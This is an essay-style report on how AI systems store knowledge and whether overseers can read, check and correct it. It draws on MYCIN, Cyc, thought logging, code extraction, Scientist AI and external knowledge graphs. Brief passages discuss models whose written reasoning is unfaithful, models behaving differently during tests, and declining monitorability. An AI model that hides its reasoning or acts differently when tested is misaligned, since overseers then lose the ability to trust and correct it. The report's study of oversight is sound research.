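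A correct statement doesn't show how a model's weights store the knowledge behind it. GPT-3.5 was trained to predict distances to City 50337, a code name for Paris, and later stated that the city was Paris, though no training text contained that statement. Its weights might link the code name directly to Paris, or they might produce "Paris" only when a question triggers the right computation.

There is little evidence that a model can state the steps it uses. Plunkett's result comes closest, because the weights the model reported describe how it compared its options. But many different computations could produce choices with the same weights, just as several methods of addition give 95. For a direct test, researchers could train two models to do the same task by different methods that give identical answers, confirm by intervention which method each uses, and ask each how it does the task.

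## What the 1970s arguments imply for oversight

If a model can't reliably describe the steps it uses, the people responsible for it need another way to find out what it has learned and to correct its mistakes. The 1970s arguments for stated knowledge suggest one:

1. People can read, check and correct knowledge that a system holds as statements.
2. Overseers, the people who decide whether and how to use an AI system, need to be able to do all of these things with what the system knows.
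3. So developers should turn the knowledge in a model's weights into statements, or keep it in a store outside the model.

The conclusion also assumes that overseers can't already read, check and correct the knowledge in weights. Earlier sections partly support this, since probes usually need sentences that people already know to be true or false, and edits change a fact without changing everything that follows from it. A second assumption, that a system can keep its abilities when its knowledge moves into statements, is harder to defend.

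### Rules that anyone could read

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program to identify the bacteria behind an infection and recommend antibiotics. Its medical knowledge consisted of several hundred if–then rules, which a separate interpreter applied. Under one rule, if a patient had bacterial meningitis, the evidence was only circumstantial and the patient was taking steroids, the program counted this as evidence for *E. coli* with a strength of 0.4 and for *Klebsiella* with a strength of 0.2. The interpreter worked backwards from a possible conclusion, checking each condition by applying other rules or asking the doctor.

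When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule the program was trying to apply. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts and novices are more likely to accept such a program if it can explain its actions. MYCIN looks close to ideal on the four tests from the 1970s dispute, because each rule is a separate line of near-English that a person can read and replace.

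William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975 and later tried to reuse its rules in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. He found that the rules lacked much of what a student needs. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN didn't contain this explanation, so it could only repeat the rule. Doctors often couldn't explain why such rules were correct either, because they didn't need the reasons to treat ordinary patients.

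The reasons behind a rule matter when a patient is unusual. A doctor who knows why the tetracycline rule exists can break it for a child whose infection may be fatal. Clancey also describes cases of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area caused by the fungus *Coccidioides*, which freak winds had carried to people who hadn't visited the valley where it normally lives. A doctor who understands how infections spread could work this out, but MYCIN's rules linked symptoms and risk factors directly to diagnoses.

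Some of MYCIN's knowledge was in the order of a rule's conditions. One rule checked that the patient was over 17, then that the patient was an alcoholic. Swapping these conditions would leave the logic unchanged, but the program would then ask whether a toddler was an alcoholic. The order contained the knowledge that children are rarely alcoholics, just as the order of the two GOAL lines in the Planner example contained knowledge about how to search.

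The order of the rules could also mislead a student. In one consultation, the program asked about surgery, then crowded living conditions, then alcohol, merely because people had entered the rules in that order. Yet the program as a whole followed a sensible strategy. It established that there was an infection, then that it was meningitis, then that it was bacterial, and only then considered particular bacteria. Nobody had written this strategy down as a statement. It came from the order of conditions across many rules, and Clancey had to draw diagrams of the program's goals to find it.

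MYCIN was partly procedural, although all its medical knowledge was in readable rules. Being readable didn't make the rules easy to correct. One rule used a table to convert the protein level in the spinal fluid into evidence for or against four kinds of meningitis, with different numbers for each of five ranges. The table reflected an expert's principle that low protein suggests a virus, and high protein suggests bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. A doctor new to the project who saw only the table would need to learn this principle before changing a number safely.

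Wallis and Shortliffe found the same kind of gap in a rule that recommends two antibiotics together without mentioning that they reinforce each other. They explained that the rules were designed mainly for efficiency. Adding a reason to every rule would help, but a convincing reason can be false. Clancey recalls that medical students learned to link low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by thinking of "bacteria eating glucose". Research had discredited this explanation, but it still helped students remember a correct rule. Someone checking the rule by its stated reason would have approved both the rule and the false explanation, much as a reader might accept Claude's false account of how it adds two numbers.

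### The cost of stating more

Clancey and a colleague rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge as NEOMYCIN, which kept the strategy separate from the medical facts. For example, one rule was to pursue any unusual causes of a disease, and a separate structure listed the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. To learn what MYCIN's rules were for, the researchers had to spend many hours questioning the people who had written them.

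Ten years after the original article, Clancey (1993) pointed out in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that stating more can also make a program less robust. NEOMYCIN had a rule to ask general questions before specific ones. A designer could replace it with the exact conditions under which asking general questions first is a good idea, for instance that the doctor is in a hurry and the symptom is rare. The program would then need information about how rare each symptom is and whether the doctor is in a hurry, and it would no longer ask general questions first in other situations where that might have helped.

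An explanation of a rule also has no natural stopping point. For the tetracycline rule, it can go from teeth to bones to the chemistry of the drug. Clancey concluded that a satisfying explanation connects the rule to something the reader already understands. By 1993 he held that whether a design is a "glass box", one that people can see into, depends on how it relates to the practices of a community. The same rules may be clear to the doctors who wrote them but not to a hospital administrator.

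MYCIN's users could read its rules, but they could check or correct them only if they already knew much of the medicine. This weakens the premise that people can read, check and correct stated knowledge. The limit matters more in areas that overseers understand less well, which is often where AI systems are most useful.

### Readable content and visible use

Wilks (1974), in *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the AI Paradigm*, compared how easily people can understand procedural and static representations, the latter being his counterpart to declarative ones. These two lines express the same rule of English grammar, first as linguists write it and then in the form used in Winograd's SHRDLU:

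```
S → NP VP
((PDEFINE SENTENCE ((PARSE NP) NIL FAIL) ((PARSE VP) FAIL FAIL RETURN)))
```

In the first line, a sentence (S) consists of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. The second line is an instruction to look for a noun phrase, then a verb phrase, and to report failure if either is missing. Wilks thought almost anyone would find the first easier to understand. He also thought the problem of duplicate copies arose because a procedure has to include how to use each piece of knowledge, so a programmer must store the same knowledge once for each kind of use.

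However, Wilks also wanted a representation to show how a system applies its knowledge to actual text, and on this point he ranked Winograd's procedural notation highest among the systems he surveyed. Roger Schank's notation recorded that a phrase described a container, a place or a time, but did not show how a program should decide which of these "in" meant. Wilks thought this decision was too important to leave to the programmer, because different ways of making it could produce very different systems.

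His comparison was an expert's judgement, not an experiment, but it fits what Clancey found. An overseer who reads a list of facts learns what knowledge the system contains, but not when or how it will use each fact. Neural networks present the opposite difficulty, because researchers can record every multiplication a network performs on a given input, and so see completely how it uses its knowledge, but can't easily tell from those numbers what the knowledge is.

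### What overseers need to know

For many purposes, overseers don't need to read, check and correct everything a system knows. Clancey granted that MYCIN solved problems well without any stated reasons or strategy. Its developers could compare its advice with that of doctors, just as regulators approve some medicines based on trials before anyone fully understands how they work. An overseer can also prevent a harmful action without correcting the belief behind it, for example by requiring a person's approval before the system sends money.

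Testing is weakest in situations nobody thought to test, and MYCIN's missing reasons would also have mattered most there. Overseers therefore most need readable knowledge when a system works in unfamiliar conditions or might behave differently during a test.

The premise is also too narrow, because an overseer wants to know more than which facts a model knows. Chalmers describes a system that represents the members of some group as often being refused loans. This may be accurate if it is a belief, but if it is a goal, people should stop the system. A perfect list of the model's facts would not distinguish these cases unless it also recorded the role of each item.

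### Whether people could write the knowledge down

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Douglas Lenat and Gary Marcus argued for explicit knowledge. Lenat had spent almost four decades on Cyc, a system in which people enter facts and rules of thumb in a formal language and an inference engine draws conclusions from them. A person can audit even a long argument because every step and the source of each premise are available. Lenat and Marcus acknowledged the old difficulty that general inference is far too slow in a logical language that can express everything English can. Cyc's developers dealt with this by adding many specialised reasoning methods. Lenat and Marcus recommended combining systems like Cyc with language models.

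Early programs handled tasks that people could explain, such as chess and medical diagnosis, long before any program could recognise a cat. Once the internet supplied enough labelled pictures and text, machines could learn the tasks that people do without being able to explain how. Some researchers complain that AI has since overcorrected, and that developers now make machines learn from examples even when people could simply have given them the rule. For instance, a hospital's list of forbidden drug combinations already exists in writing, so having a network infer it from old prescriptions gains nothing.

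The reply begins with the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can tell. He called such knowledge tacit, a word Davies used differently, for knowledge with a single internal cause. *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026) recalls that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought computers could never drive cars, because driving relies on skills that nobody can write out as instructions. Driverless cars now carry passengers, so Dreyfus was wrong about what computers could do. He may still have been right that nobody can write out the skills, since the cars' developers rely heavily on networks trained on examples. *AI and Body Knowing* (Lowney, 2026) treats AI's recent progress as strong support for Polanyi.

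Writing knowledge by hand was also expensive. Developers of expert systems, programs like MYCIN, had to elicit knowledge from experts, put it into a formal language and keep it up to date, and the results were fragile. According to Leung, Shen and Ye (2026), in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, developers in the 1980s and 1990s called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, and it was among the main reasons expert systems failed to scale.

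Both points count against the idea that developers could replace a large model's weights with statements and keep the same abilities. Neither shows that statements are useless for knowledge people already have in writing. It is more realistic to ask how much of a model's knowledge developers can move into statements, and what the weights would still have to do.

### Four ways of making knowledge readable

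Chalmers proposes thought logging, in which a second system records an AI system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as it runs. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, then the goal of making that move. More ambitious versions would also record the system's reasons and the mechanism behind each entry. A complete log is impossible because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or Tuesday, along with infinitely many similar things. Chalmers therefore suggests recording only the judgements that are active at the time, or those that matter most.

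He expects this to take decades, because each current method supplies only part of what a log needs. Causal tracing and most probes test one claim at a time, and a researcher has to choose it in advance. Sparse autoencoders don't require this choice, but they find concepts more readily than whole claims. One study of an Anthropic model found features for just over half of London's 32 boroughs, and even a full set would not show which boroughs the model represents as expensive. Even better tools could not make a log complete. In most of Cummins's versions of the chess program that brings its queen out early, no judgement about queens ever becomes active, so an accurate log would not include the habit.

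Another approach turns a trained network into a program. In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time and carry a set of numbers from each step to the next. Their method converts those numbers into whole numbers, tabulates how they change with each input, and searches for a simple formula that reproduces the table.

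Adding two binary numbers from right to left is an easy illustration. The network has to remember only whether to carry a 1. With two digits and the carry, each of which is 0 or 1, the table has eight rows. Three lines of code can replace it:

```
total = a + b + carry
digit = total % 2
carry = total // 2
```

The second line takes the remainder after dividing the total by 2, and the third takes the whole part of the quotient. If both digits are 1 and there is no carry, the total is 2, so the program writes 0 and carries 1. A person can verify that the program is correct for numbers of any length, which no amount of testing could establish.

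The method produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 couldn't solve when asked to write the code. Unlike Claude's account of its addition, these programs were derived from the networks' own computation. But the networks were tiny and each did a single job, and a table of every possible internal state would be infeasible for a language model. The programs are still procedures, but people can inspect them because they are short and in a language people understand. Knowledge therefore doesn't have to be declarative for people to inspect it.

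In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system designed around explicit explanations from the start. It would have no goals of its own in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use the theories to answer questions with probabilities. If people can read the theories, an overseer could examine what a prediction assumes and see how confident the system is in it. But trained networks would still have to generate the theories and estimate the probabilities, and the theories would not show why the system had failed to think of a better one. Scientist AI is also a research plan, so there are no results from a full system.

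The fourth approach keeps knowledge outside the model and lets the model read it. MeLLo did this with corrected facts, and many commercial systems do it with documents. Leung and colleagues describe a version for procedures, the goal-oriented graph. Each point in the graph is a goal, and the links show which goals a system must achieve before others. In the game Minecraft, for example, a diamond axe requires diamonds, mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, and making the pickaxe requires iron. In this report's terms, the graph is a declarative representation of know-how. For each task, a search retrieves the relevant part of the graph, and a language model uses it to write a plan. If a step fails, the model can look up which requirement was missing.

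In the reported test, a language model built the graph from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files. On tasks that involved crafting diamond items, Llama 3.2-Vision succeeded 66.1% of the time with the graph, while every comparison method scored zero. Gemma 3 succeeded 31.7% of the time with the graph. Nobody has yet tested the approach outside Minecraft, whose recipes are fixed and fully documented. Hospital procedures contain more exceptions and loops, such as adjusting a dose until it works, which the current graphs can't represent.

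Leung and colleagues acknowledge that the model still decides whether a goal has been achieved. If it wrongly treats "the patient has no allergies" as established, the record of its progress through the graph will still look orderly and complete to an overseer. The graph can also leave out priorities, as MYCIN's rules did. A surgical goal might require both stabilising the patient and reviewing the insurance, and unless somebody adds that the first is urgent, the graph permits either order. And because a language model builds the graph, the graph can contain the same mistakes about the order of steps that it is supposed to prevent.

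| Approach | What people could inspect | What stays in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Thought logging | Judgements and goals that are active while the system runs | Inactive knowledge, and habits that involve no judgement |
| Extracting code | The whole procedure, for a small network with one job | Nothing, if the code replaces the network |
| Scientist AI | Theories, and the probability of each answer | The ability to generate theories and estimate probabilities |
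| External documents and graphs | Stored facts, goals and requirements | The understanding of the stored text, and the judgement of when a condition holds |

Editing extracted code or an external document changes what the system does, provided that the system uses it, but editing a log does not, because the log only describes the system. The log meets Smith's condition that an observer can read the knowledge there, but fails his condition that the same structure must produce the behaviour. A log would help overseers find a false belief, but they would still need something like model editing, with the limits already described, to correct it.

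Another weakness of external stores is that a language model has usually learned something about the same subject in training. If a hospital corrects a dose in its documents, the old dose may remain in the weights, and the correction takes effect only if the search finds the document and the model follows it. Using external statements to oversee a model therefore requires checking how the model uses them, as Wilks's concern about application would suggest.

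Written reasoning is a partial alternative that needs no special tools. When a model works through a problem in text before it answers, an overseer or another program can check that text for signs of a mistake or a harmful plan. Chalmers notes that such text is often unfaithful to the model's internal processes and is likely to leave out important beliefs and goals. The text is most useful when the model depends on what it writes, and developers can't assume that dependence will last. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that monitorability, meaning how well people can detect what a model is doing from evidence such as its reasoning, had declined in GPT-6 Astra.

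### When reuse is a risk

McCarthy counted it as an advantage that a system could use one statement for purposes its author hadn't considered, but this is also a hazard for an overseer. A model that knows which household chemicals react dangerously can use that fact to warn someone who is about to mix two cleaning products, but it could also use it to help someone poison a neighbour. The better a system is at reusing what it knows, the less its developers can predict how it will use a fact from the fact's original purpose.

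Developers might respond by removing dangerous knowledge. The Eiffel Tower example shows why this is difficult even in a logical database. Suppose someone wants the system to stop answering that the tower is in France. Deleting a line that states this does not help if the system can still derive it from the facts that the tower is in Paris and that Paris is a city of France, together with the rule that connects them. At least one of those three must also be deleted. Deleting the tower's city loses a harmless fact, deleting the link between Paris and France affects every other landmark in Paris, and deleting the rule affects every city. A dangerous recipe may likewise follow from a few pieces of ordinary chemistry, each of which students need.

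In a database, an engineer can at least run the prover to check whether it still derives the unwanted answer. No equivalent check exists for a network, and attempts to remove knowledge from trained models are often incomplete. Filtering the training data may not be enough either, because a model may infer a fact even if developers have removed every document that states it, as GPT-3.5 did with "City 50337".

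If a network has learned a fact separately in each direction, removing its answer to "what does this mixture produce?" may leave its answer to "how could someone produce this gas?" intact. If it has learned the fact once and uses it for both questions, a single change might remove the danger, but it would also remove the safety warning. Developers would need to know which is true of each dangerous fact before choosing a method, and the evidence in earlier sections suggests that this varies from fact to fact.

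An external store has a clear advantage for sensitive knowledge that developers can identify beforehand, because they can keep a document out of the training data, let only approved users' queries reach it, and delete it later. This protects the knowledge only as long as the model can't work it out from what remains in its weights. Anyone who steals a readable store can also read it directly, while someone who steals a model's weights still has to extract the knowledge.
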